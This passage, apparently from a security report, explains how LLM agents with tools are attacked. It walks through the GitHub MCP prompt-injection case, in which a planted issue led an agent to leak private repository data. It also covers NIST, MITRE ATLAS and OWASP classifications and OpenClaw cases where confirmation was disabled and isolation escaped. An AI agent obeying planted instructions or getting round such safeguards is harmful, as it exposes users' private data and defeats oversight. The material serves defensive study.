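The trifecta has two larger limitations. It covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*, so an agent without private data could pass the test and still delete files or make payments. It also rules out many products that people want. An ordinary mail assistant has all three properties, because strangers can write to the inbox, the inbox is private, and the assistant needs to send replies.

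### The GitHub MCP case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents an attack in which a single server supplied all three properties. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server, using a demonstration account with one public repository (a store of code and related files) and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an "issue".

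1. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository, containing instructions to publish information about the owner.
2. The user asked the agent to look at that repository's open issues.
3. The agent listed the issues and read the planted one.
4. It read data from the private repositories.
5. It put some of that data into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

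The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. The agent used ordinary functions for reading issues, reading files and proposing changes, and no tool was malicious or broken. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could access private data because the server used the user's account.

Invariant Labs published a successful run of this demonstration but no success rate, so it shows that the sequence is possible but not how often it would work. The company also sells tools for detecting such attacks. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, so a careful user could have intervened. Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but it gives no figures.

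In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, a commenter called losvedir pointed out that GitHub already offered tokens limited to a single repository. With one of those, the agent couldn't have read the private data. Invariant Labs also recommends limiting access, but considers token permissions too rigid for many agents. A single-repository token wouldn't have hindered the user here, because the task concerned one public repository. The rigidity is a bigger problem for someone who uses one agent across many projects.

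Invariant Labs proposes a rule that allows only one repository per session. If $r(c)$ is the repository named in a call $c$, the rule blocks $c_t$ whenever an earlier call $c_s$ in the session has $r(c_s) \neq r(c_t)$. Applying the rule doesn't require guessing anyone's intentions. It would have stopped the attack at the fourth step, but it would also stop a user from copying code between two of their own projects.

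GitHub later added defences to the server, which now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default (GitHub, 2025). Visible instructions would still reach the model. An optional "lockdown mode" also withholds public-repository content written by anyone without push access (permission to change the repository's code). This would have hidden the planted issue, but it would also hide genuine bug reports from outsiders. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called an earlier proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude" for this reason.

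Lockdown mode also had a flaw in its use of delegated authority. When one server handled several users, it used the first user's credentials to check who had push access, even for later users. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, explains that the server could therefore treat the wrong people as trusted and pass an outsider's text to the model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), the flaw affected versions from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2. The advisory's test confirmed that two users shared the faulty component but did not include an injection.

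### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta beyond data theft. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had compared with his own idea. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
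- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers deletions, payments and other actions that the trifecta omits. If a task needs all three properties in Meta's rule, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant much like the one in the running example, and each way of satisfying the rule has a drawback or leaves a weakness.

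| Property given up | How the mail assistant would work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | A trusted contact may forward a planted message |
| B | It runs without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | It is of little use for a real inbox |
| C | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The person may approve without reading, or the assistant may give a false summary |

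Meta's diagram originally labelled pairs of properties "safe". Critics objected that an agent with A and C can do damage without any private data. The definition of B partly answers this objection because it covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent that can delete important files already has B. The rule then depends on correctly identifying every sensitive system. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other protections and accepts that a design can satisfy it and still fail.

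Meta's rule applies only within a single session, but an agent's saved notes can carry an attacker's instructions into the next one. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start because its context is empty. For the rule to still work, the application would have to treat saved notes as untrustworthy input.

Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, an agent could search the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access once the application has switched off its communication. Switching off communication prevents a leak, but the web text is still in the context and could still cause a harmful edit to an internal system. To stay within two properties, the agent would also have to lose the ability to change state.

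Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available, mainly because the alternatives are weak. He cites a 2025 study in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, with success rates above 90% for most. The rule limits what an agent can do, so it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. For agents that need all three properties, though, it still relies on human approval, which has the failures already described.

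### Effects that can and cannot be undone

A manipulated call can cause anything from a brief inconvenience to permanent harm, depending on whether its effects can be undone. If an attacker induces the mail assistant to write a misleading draft, the user can delete it. A bad edit to a document with version history can also be reversed if someone notices it and the earlier version survives. If the assistant forwards private mail to the attacker, deleting the sent copy doesn't remove the attacker's copy. In the GitHub case, the owner could close the pull request, but anyone who had read it would still know the salary. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but the user can't count on it.

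Whether an action can be undone depends on the surrounding system as well as the action itself. Editing a file is easy to undo in a repository that keeps every version, but an automatic process might publish the change within minutes. A draft is harmless unless another program sends it. A developer assessing an action therefore has to follow its consequences until a person or an independent control makes another decision. OpenAI calls the most serious outcome before that point the "maximum completed effect".

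OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it goes out. Approval controls the reply, but by then the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. Read access therefore needs its own limits, even though reading changes nothing in the outside system.

Stopping an agent after an attack takes more than one action. Ending its task may leave a valid token with another service, while revoking the credential may not stop work already in progress. OpenAI therefore recommends that response teams be able to do both, and that they check whether any data has already leaked.

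## How do NIST and MITRE classify attacks that pass through tools?

NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publish classifications of attacks on AI systems. NIST sorts attacks by when they occur in a system's life cycle and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. MITRE breaks an attack into the steps an intruder takes. As a result, running a tool call has its own entry in MITRE's scheme but not in NIST's.

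### Two editions of the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the machine-learning life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems, they still divide the stages mainly into training and deployment, and they call attacks on a deployed model inference-time attacks. Every version of the mail attack is an inference-time attack, whether the assistant writes a false summary or forwards the whole inbox.

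NIST then lists common practices that expose applications to inference-time attacks, including output handling and agents. Both were already listed in the 2023 edition, which NIST published in January 2024.

| Practice | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions in the prompt | Listed | Listed |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Listed | Dropped |
| Outside data read at run time | Listed | Listed |
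| Output handling | Output may fill part of a web page or form a command | Adds that the command may run without human supervision and cause harm downstream |
| Agents | Output may select and run outside code, and the results return to the model | Adds that hostile text can hijack the agent into actions the attacker chose |

In both editions, the entry on agents refers back to output handling, where an agent processes the model's output, and to reading outside data at run time, where it returns the results to the model as new context. In the notation for the agent loop, output handling covers the move from $C_t$ to $E_t$, and reading outside data covers the move from $O_t$ to $H_{t+1}$. NIST has therefore described the whole loop since January 2024, but as a design that makes attacks possible. It has never divided an attack into stages along the loop.

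The 2025 edition also added a short section on the security of agents. Vassilev and colleagues reason that existing categories of attack, including direct and indirect prompt injection, apply to agents because agents rely on generative models to plan and act. Tools increase the potential harm because an attacker can use a hijacked agent to run arbitrary code or steal data. The section introduces no new category and describes research on agent security as still in its early stages.

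### Actions classified by the attacker's goal

The NIST taxonomy has no execution stage, so it classifies a harmful action under the goal it serves. Vassilev and colleagues give an example almost identical to the mail assistant, in which an attacker prompts a model in an email client to forward mail to an inbox the attacker controls. They list it under "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), a form of privacy compromise.

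Other actions fit the categories less well. The 2025 edition treats hijacking an agent to perform a task other than the user's as an integrity violation, and a fraudulent payment would presumably belong there too. That group's identifier is NISTAML.027, which the index calls "Misaligned Outputs". The name doesn't suit a bank transfer because it describes the text that requested the payment, not the payment itself.

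Classifying attacks by goal captures those that a search for harmful tool calls would miss. An attacker may want to prevent calls altogether, and can use injected text to tell a model that it isn't allowed to use a search function, or to instruct it to replace letters in retrieved text with lookalikes so that later calls fail. Vassilev and colleagues class both as attacks on availability. In the running example, a planted message could stop the assistant from searching the inbox. The user would lose a service they rely on, even though the assistant had taken no unwanted action.

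The goals changed between editions. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues put malicious emails that spread from one assistant to another under "abuse", a broad category for turning a system to the attacker's own purposes. The 2025 edition replaced abuse with "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions set by the system's owner, and moved the self-spreading emails to integrity violations. A count of integrity attacks could therefore rise between editions even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

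### What the NIST definitions include and leave out

NIST defines indirect prompt injection by the attacker's control of a resource that the model reads, so the definition extends easily to tool descriptions on a hostile MCP server.

NIST's category of indirect prompt injection may also cover false facts. Among the techniques for indirect injection, Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge base poisoning, in which an attacker plants a document to steer the answers to particular questions. They don't require the document to contain an instruction. On this reading, the false supplier address in a directory would count as indirect prompt injection, although it contains no command.

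Malicious code in a working tool is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, but the tools that Hu and colleagues built steal files with ordinary code that the model never reads. The 2025 edition mentions third-party plugins as a supply-chain dependency, though model poisoning is the only supply-chain attack in its index. The 2023 edition listed control of source code, including third-party libraries, among the capabilities of attackers on generative systems, and the 2025 edition dropped it.

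NIST's advice on defence has changed more than its classification. The 2023 edition recommended defending against indirect injection by training the model further, filtering retrieved text, using another model as a moderator, and looking for anomalies inside the model. The 2025 edition adds that developers may design applications assuming that injection is possible, for example by using several models with different permissions or by letting a model reach untrusted data only through a narrow interface. Such designs can limit what a manipulated model can do, so the defences now address action execution even though the taxonomy has no stage for it.

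NIST has since taken up agents in separate work. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, asked the public for information on securing agents, and proposed control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. These projects concern standards and safeguards, so they don't by themselves add a stage to the taxonomy. NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues notes an index error that a future revision may correct, but lists no successor to the 2025 edition.

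### How MITRE ATLAS works

MITRE's classification, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders attack computer networks. A *tactic* is an attacker's goal, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. A *technique* is a way of achieving that goal, and may have narrower sub-techniques. A *case study* describes an incident or demonstration as a series of techniques.

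In the 2026.07 release of the ATLAS data, MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and links 14 of them to counterparts in ATT&CK. The two exceptions are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it. MITRE therefore classifies attacks on agents mostly by stages taken from conventional network intrusions.

One of the inherited tactics, Execution, is different from action execution. MITRE defines the tactic as an attempt to "run malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software". When the mail assistant forwards private mail, the mail tool runs its usual code with a recipient that the attacker chose, so no malicious code runs.

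MITRE nevertheless classifies these attacks under Execution. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, lists the technique of invoking an agent's tools under both Execution and Privilege Escalation. MITRE also places prompt injection under Execution in its investigation of the OpenClaw agent. The tactic thus covers both the model reading planted instructions and the application running the resulting call, which are separate steps in the agent loop. An attack reported as having "reached Execution" in ATLAS may therefore not have run any tool.

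### From compromised plugins to invoked tools

Version 5.0.0 of MITRE ATLAS was the first large revision for agents. MITRE prepared it with Zenity, which sells security products for agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) dates it to September 2025, although Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* refers to an October update. It contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies.

MITRE listed 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, while Zenity counts 14. The difference is a sub-technique for prompt injections that wait for a trigger, which is missing from Zenity's list. Several of the additions describe steps in an attack through tools:

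- **Discovering tool definitions.** The attacker finds out which tools an agent has. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* mentions the ability to send email as something worth finding, because it offers a way to get data out.
- **Collecting data from agent tools.** The attacker prompts the agent to retrieve information through its tools.
- **Exfiltration through tool invocation.** The attacker uses a tool that can write or send data to pass information out. According to MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, the information may travel in the tool's arguments as part of an action that looks legitimate, and the destination may be an inbox.
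- **Context poisoning.** The attacker plants text in an agent's memory or in a long conversation, where it continues to affect the agent's behaviour.

The revision also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation" (AML.T0053). The new name is more accurate for many of these attacks because they don't require the attacker to compromise a tool. In the GitHub attack described by Invariant Labs, every tool worked as designed, and the attacker only needed to influence the agent's calls to them.

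MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* defines the technique as using access to an agent to invoke its tools. It notes that an agent may have tools that its users can't reach directly, which helps explain why Privilege Escalation is one of its tactics. This is the confused deputy problem again. One mitigation that PromptRiskDB lists is to have tools inherit their access controls from the user or agent that invokes them. Inheriting them from the user would help with a shared service account, but it would do little for the mail assistant when it acts with its user's own authority, since that user is allowed to read and send all the mail.

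Version 5.0.0 also introduced a maturity rating for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The rating describes the evidence for a technique in general, not how often it succeeds or how much damage it does.

### The releases since then

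MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, in October 2025, the only new tactic since version 5.0.0. It covers movement from one part of an AI environment to another. MITRE describes agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. The tactic could describe an attacker who uses one agent to reach others, but it isn't a stage for tool calls.

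The growth has been in techniques, and Zenity's account of the first update of 2026 describes five that its researchers helped to shape. In one, an attacker destroys data through an agent's tools. According to MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, this applies to tools that can change data, and the attacker aims to interrupt access to systems and services. Another, AI Agent Clickbait, uses web pages to lure a browsing agent into clicking a link or copying code. The other three are harvesting credentials through an agent's tools, planting data for those tools to find, and misusing an AI service's API.

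The last of these came from a case called SesameOp, in which attackers used OpenAI's Assistants API as a hidden channel to send commands to a backdoor and receive its responses. The attackers did not need to deceive an agent, so ATLAS covers more than ways to manipulate agents.

Vectra AI reports that ATLAS version 5.4.0, in February 2026, added "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" and "Escape to Host", which means breaking out of an isolated environment onto the computer that runs it. ATLAS now has four entries with confusingly similar names.

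| ATLAS entry | What happens | Equivalent for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | The attacker offers a malicious tool to others | Someone lists a harmful mail tool in a marketplace |
| Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) | The victim invokes a malicious tool through an agent | The user connects that tool and asks for a summary |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | The attacker alters a harmless tool that the agent already has | Someone changes the description or code of the existing mail tool |
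| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | The attacker plants content where an agent's tools will find it | Someone sends the planted email |

MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers tools that arrive with installed software and remote tools that the user connects. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) describes altering an existing tool to keep long-term influence over an agent. The alterations include changes to descriptions and parameters, hidden logic, and redirected outputs. This technique groups hidden code with descriptions and arguments, which Zhang and colleagues tested separately with very different results. Recording an attack as AML.T0110 therefore gives a defender too little information to choose between screening descriptions, filtering arguments and inspecting code.

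Zenity's description of the entry for tool data also includes "malicious or inaccurate content", so the entry covers a false address as well as a planted instruction.

The link to defences is also incomplete. MITRE's D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defensive methods, reproduces the ATLAS techniques and is meant to connect them to the digital objects an attack touches, but its pages for poisoned tools, tool definitions and data destruction do not list any yet.

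ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in version 5.0.0 to 84 in version 5.1.0 of November 2025, according to Vectra AI. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one MITRE project, which began in 2024 and completed a phase with the April 2026 updates, helped to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. The number of entries in ATLAS is a poor measure of how the threat is growing, because it also depends on how finely MITRE divides attacks and how many people contribute.

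In the 2026.07 release, techniques also have labels for the kind of system they apply to, including "Agentic AI". Techniques with this label don't necessarily pass through a tool. For example, the technique of obtaining a publicly available model has it, along with the labels for predictive and generative AI.

### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to analyse four cases involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's systems without continuous supervision. Developers extend it with packages called skills.

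| Case | How the attack began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed controls (AML.CS0048) | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet | The researcher obtained stored credentials and used the chat to run skills, gaining full control inside the agent's container |
| Poisoned skill (AML.CS0049) | Researchers published a skill containing a hidden malicious prompt | Using the skill allowed arbitrary code to run on the user's system |
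| One-click takeover (AML.CS0050) | A user followed a link to a crafted web page | The attack changed the agent's settings, escaped its isolated environment and ran commands on the computer |
| Remote control (AML.CS0051) | The agent read a web page containing an indirect prompt injection | The agent called an unrestricted execution tool, and the attack planted instructions in its future system prompts |

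Only the remote-control case clearly follows the path of the mail attack, from a tool return through the model to a harmful action. In the first case, the researcher wrote to the agent directly, so the attack didn't need a planted tool return. In the one-click takeover, the web page reached the agent's local gateway by forging a request from the user's browser, and MITRE's summary describes no step that depended on misleading the model. The vulnerability is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2026-25253.

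The one-click case also shows how an attacker can remove a safeguard before using a tool. MITRE notes that an intruder could turn off user confirmation by changing OpenClaw's configuration. If confirmation was the only check, the application would run every call the model wrote, so $E_t = C_t$. The attack affects action execution without changing the model's output.

MITRE identifies prompt injection (direct and indirect), tool invocation, and changes to the agent's configuration as common elements in its investigation. The accompanying announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), refers to "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely, which is a stronger claim. A technique is a chokepoint if blocking it closes off the attacker's routes, and appearing often in four selected cases doesn't establish this. For example, blocking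 prompt injection would probably not have stopped the one-click takeover.

Configuration changes may be the most urgent of the three, because MITRE listed their mitigation as still under investigation. For prompt injection, MITRE already recommended screening with guardrails and restricting tool calls that result from untrusted data.

MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but adds that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. The seven were probably new to ATLAS and prompted by OpenClaw, rather than possible only against it. Some of the underlying weaknesses could clearly exist in other agents. For example, OpenClaw stored text from web pages, commands from the user and output from skills in the same memory, without recording how much to trust each one. An agent with such a memory can later act on a stranger's text as if the user had written it.

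All four cases came from researchers, so they show that these attacks are possible but not how often criminals carry them out. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads of the poisoned skill within an hour, after the researchers exploited flaws in the skill registry to make the skill look trustworthy. It doesn't say how many of those downloads led to someone running the skill.

### The mail assistant in both schemes

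The two schemes divide the mail attack differently.

| Event | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends the planted message | Resource control, a capability | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning |
| The model follows the instructions | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| The assistant retrieves private mail | No separate entry | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools |
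| The application runs the forwarding call | No separate entry | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The attacker receives the mail | Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

NIST added a named example of this attack and a discussion of agents, but did not add a stage. MITRE added several techniques to ATLAS and spread most of them across existing tactics. The extra detail in ATLAS helps defenders because each row suggests a different place to intervene. Even if an application can't prevent the injection, it could restrict what the assistant retrieves, or refuse the forwarding call after the assistant has retrieved the mail.

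Neither scheme fully distinguishes the four outcomes of the running example. In NIST's scheme, the attacker's goal, capability and life-cycle stage are the same whether the model ignores the message or the attacker receives the private mail. In ATLAS, an analyst could leave out tool invocation when the model ignores the message. But a call that the application blocks, an outgoing message that bounces and a successful theft could all appear as the same technique unless the analyst also records the result.

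The schemes also differ when the user has asked the assistant to send something. Suppose the user asks it to email a report, and a poisoned tool description makes it use the attacker's address. Under NIST's scheme, this is still resource control leading to a loss of privacy. In ATLAS, "AI Agent Tool Invocation" fits less well, because the user wanted the mail tool to run and the attacker changed only the recipient. MITRE covers this case in its entry on exfiltration, where it notes that a poisoned tool can alter the inputs and destination of a separate, legitimate tool.

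## How does OWASP tell unsafe handling of output from excessive agency?

OWASP distinguishes two faults that could let the mail assistant forward private mail. In improper output handling, the application passes the model's output to the mail service without checking it. In excessive agency, the assistant is able to send mail even though its task doesn't require it. Both appear in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). NIST and MITRE mostly classify what an attacker does, whereas these two entries describe weaknesses that a developer can fix.

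### Where the output goes

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines improper output handling as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it reaches other components. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so an application that passes output on unchecked gives that person indirect access to the components that receive it. The danger depends on which component receives the output, because each treats different characters as commands.

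| Destination | What can go wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | The output changes or destroys records, or retrieves the wrong ones | Queries that the developer wrote, with the model supplying only values |
| Web page | The reader's browser runs a script hidden in the output (cross-site scripting) | Encoding, which makes the browser display the script as text |
| Shell, a program that runs typed commands | The computer runs the attacker's commands | Keeping model output out of the shell |
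| Terminal, the window that displays a program's text | Control characters clear the screen, hide text or fake a prompt | Removing or encoding control characters |
| Client that fetches links automatically | The client sends private data to the attacker inside a web address | Restricting which servers the client may contact |

Several of these remedies are old and reliable. In a parameterised query, the application sends the database a fixed command and the values separately, so a value can't turn into a command. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools for agents, points out that this works because a database separates commands from values, as a browser separates markup from text. A language model has no such separation, so developers can protect the database from the model more dependably than the model from a planted email.

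Parameterised queries help only when the model supplies a value, such as a customer's name. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat feature to delete every table in a database, and the model writes the whole query. The query is valid, but its command is harmful. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* advises developers not to execute model-written SQL directly and to use strict query builders, which assemble queries from permitted parts.

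Terminals are a less familiar destination for model output, and they interpret certain character sequences as instructions to change colours or move the cursor. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* describes command-line programs that print model output without encoding these sequences, and its test cases include clearing the screen and displaying hidden text. MITRE warns in its catalogue of software weaknesses that the sequences can also produce fake prompts. A person at the terminal might therefore approve something other than what the screen shows.

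Many chat clients display Markdown and load any image that the output refers to, so data can leak through an image's web address even if the agent has no tool for loading images. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, calls this Markdown exfiltration.

### The three causes of excessive agency

Encoding and validation do little to stop a well-formed request that the agent should never have been able to make. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that result from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, and attributes them to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

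| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | A tool chosen for reading documents can also change and delete them | Use a tool that can only read |
| Permissions | A tool that reads a database logs in with an account that can also change records | Use a read-only account |
| Autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking | Require the user's approval before deletion |

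A tool's functionality is what it offers to the model, while its permissions are what the database or mail service allows the tool's account to do. If a developer removes the delete function but leaves the account unchanged, the model can no longer request a deletion, but malicious code inside the tool can still delete data. If the developer restricts only the account, the model can still request a deletion, but the database will block it.

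OWASP's main scenario is nearly identical to the running example and includes one remedy for each cause. The developer could choose a tool that can only read mail, obtain read-only access to the mailbox, or have the user review and send every draft. The first two would stop the forwarding whatever the model wrote, while the third depends on the user reading the draft.

OWASP adds that limiting the rate of outgoing mail would reduce the damage. This advice suited the 2023 edition better, because the attacker in that edition's *LLM08* used the mailbox to send spam, which requires many messages. The 2025 edition changed the attack to theft but kept the advice, although a single message might contain everything the attacker wants.

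### Faults without an attacker

According to OWASP, excessive agency exists "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Possible causes include hallucination, a badly written but innocent prompt, an injected instruction, a compromised tool, and another agent under an attacker's control. The fault is in what the application permits, so it exists before anything goes wrong. A developer can find it by comparing what the agent can do with what its job requires, without testing any attacks.

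It also means that the remedy needn't depend on the cause. A read-only account prevents a deletion whether the model is confused or hijacked. OWASP therefore advises having the downstream system, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed. In the announcement of the latest edition (OWASP, 2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly argues that security has to assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and that enforceable controls should limit what these systems can access, decide and do.

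The definition of excessive agency works less well when an attacker misuses a power the agent needs. Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to send a report, and a planted message changes the recipient. The assistant needed both the function and the permission to send, so only its autonomy could be excessive. The 2023 edition recommended human approval for "all actions", which would have included this one. The 2025 edition recommends it for "high-impact actions", and the developer has to decide whether sending a report is one of them.

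Some practitioners object to the emphasis on limiting agents. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. This is a reasonable objection to approval steps that slow down urgent repairs. It is much less convincing against OWASP's other two remedies, removing functions and removing permissions that the task doesn't need. An agent that repairs software may need to change code, but it probably doesn't need to send mail from the owner's account.

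### Changes across three editions

OWASP has kept both categories in every edition since 2023, but it has changed their scope and dropped a third entry that fell between them.

| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output handling | LLM02, "insecure output handling": lists shells and browsers as examples | LLM05, "improper output handling": adds database queries, file paths and email templates | LLM10: adds terminals, code editors, clients that fetch links, and insecure code written by assistants |
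| Excessive agency | LLM08: approval for all actions | LLM06: approval for high-impact actions; adds compromised agents as a trigger | LLM03: refers readers to OWASP's separate list for agents |
| Insecure plugin design | LLM07 | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |

The number in each identifier is the entry's rank, so an identifier without a year is ambiguous. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition, but in the 2026 edition it means unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security company, notes that output handling fell five places even though its scope grew. OWASP used incident data in the ranking for the first time in the 2026 edition, alongside its usual vote.

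Some apparent additions were already in the older text. OWASP's *LLM02*, the 2023 entry on output handling, didn't list database queries among its common examples, but it included the scenario about deleting every table. The 2025 edition listed such queries as a common example and added parameterised queries as a remedy. The destinations added in 2026 extend the entry more substantially because they include programs that only display output. A developer who thinks of output handling as checking what the model sends to databases and shells could easily overlook the chat window.

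OWASP's entry on excessive agency addresses the agent loop more directly in the 2025 version than in the 2023 version. The 2023 version mentions a malicious plugin as one possible cause of problems. The 2025 version explains that agents call a model repeatedly and use earlier results to direct later calls, and it lists an earlier call to a compromised tool as a source of prompt injection. OWASP thus describes how a tool return can lead to a harmful action, though it doesn't divide the attack into stages.

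OWASP's *LLM07*, insecure plugin design, covered flaws in how developers built plugins, as many people then called tools. It describes plugins that accept one free-text field instead of separate arguments, or raw SQL instead of values. Other plugins treat everything from the model as though the user had written it, so they act on an attacker's text with the user's authority, which is a version of the confused deputy problem. The entry also states that the application has no control over a plugin's execution. This is no longer true of most tools, because the application can check their calls before running them.

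Accounts differ on what became of the entry. Respan's guide divides it between excessive agency and supply chain, OWASP's category for compromised components from outside suppliers. Elevate Consult's *OWASP LLM Top 10* divides it between excessive agency and improper output handling. OWASP's own wording fits the second account better:

- The 2023 plugin entry recommended OWASP's standard for verifying application security, together with automated tests of the code. The same advice appears in the 2025 entry on excessive agency, but not in the 2023 version of that entry.
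- The plugin entry warned about raw SQL. The 2025 entry on output handling warns about running model-written SQL without parameters, which is much the same fault seen from the sending side.
- The plugin entry explicitly left third-party plugins to the supply-chain category, so that part had little to move.

This reorganisation made the remedies overlap more than the definitions do. OWASP describes unsafe output handling as insufficient scrutiny and distinguishes it from excessive agency, but since 2025 its remedies for excessive agency have included sanitising the model's inputs and outputs. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to app developers, similarly recommends checking function calls before they run. According to Respan, the 2026 entry also calls for a policy engine that rechecks a privileged call's intent and arguments at execution time.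 A developer who follows the entry on excessive agency will therefore also fix some output-handling faults.

### Cases on the boundary

The easiest way to separate the two categories is to imagine fixing one fault at a time. If the harm would remain after the application made the output safe for its destination, the agent probably has too much agency. If the harm would remain after the agent lost every power it didn't need, the application may be handling the output unsafely. Some cases meet both conditions, and a few meet neither.

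| Case | Improper output handling? | Excessive agency? | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written SQL runs on a read-only account | Yes | Only if the account can read more than the task needs | Queries written by the developer, and access to fewer tables |
| The same SQL runs on an account that can write | Yes | Yes, if the task only needs reading | A read-only account prevents changes; developer-written queries also limit what the model can read |
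| A valid call deletes the wrong file | No | Yes, if the call needed approval or the task needed no deletion | Approval that shows the file, or a tool that can't delete |
| The mail assistant forwards private mail while summarising | No | Yes, through all three causes | A reading tool, read-only access, or approval |
| The mail assistant sends a requested report to the attacker | Only on a broad reading of "validation" | Only through autonomy | A fixed recipient, or approval that shows the address |

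The first two cases involve the same output and differ only in the account. With read-only access, a manipulated query can't delete anything, but it can still reveal another customer's records. OWASP's example is an agent that recommends products, which needs to read the products table and no others. A feature that updates orders needs some write access, but the developer could limit it by giving the model a function that changes only one order at a time.

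Deleting the wrong file is harder to catch. The file exists and is in a permitted folder, and the call has the right format, so it passes encoding and format checks. If the model had written a path outside the permitted folder, that would be an output-handling problem, because the application could detect it without knowing what the user wanted. If no attacker was involved and the model picked the wrong file, the 2026 edition offers a further category, "misinformation". Respan explains that OWASP uses this term for output that is wrong, and improper output handling for the unsafe use of output. An incorrect file name could count as misinformation once a tool relies on it.

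The overlap between these categories depends on what counts as validation. Comparing every recipient and file name with the user's request is a form of validation, and if it counts here, almost any harmful tool call shows improper output handling. OWASP's examples allow for this overlap. Under output handling, it describes a general-purpose model whose unchecked response triggers an administrative function and shuts down a plugin. Validation could prevent this, but so could removing the administrative function, which is the remedy for excessive functionality.

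A narrower reading of output handling is more useful to developers. Under this reading, output handling covers only whether a destination can safely interpret what it receives, while excessive agency covers whether the agent should be able to act at all. Whoever maintains the web page is then responsible for a cross-site scripting fault, and whoever chose the agent's tools is responsible for an unnecessary sending function. The report sent to the wrong address still doesn't fit fully into either category. Catching that error requires a person or some part of the application to compare the recipient with what the user asked for.

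### EchoLeak

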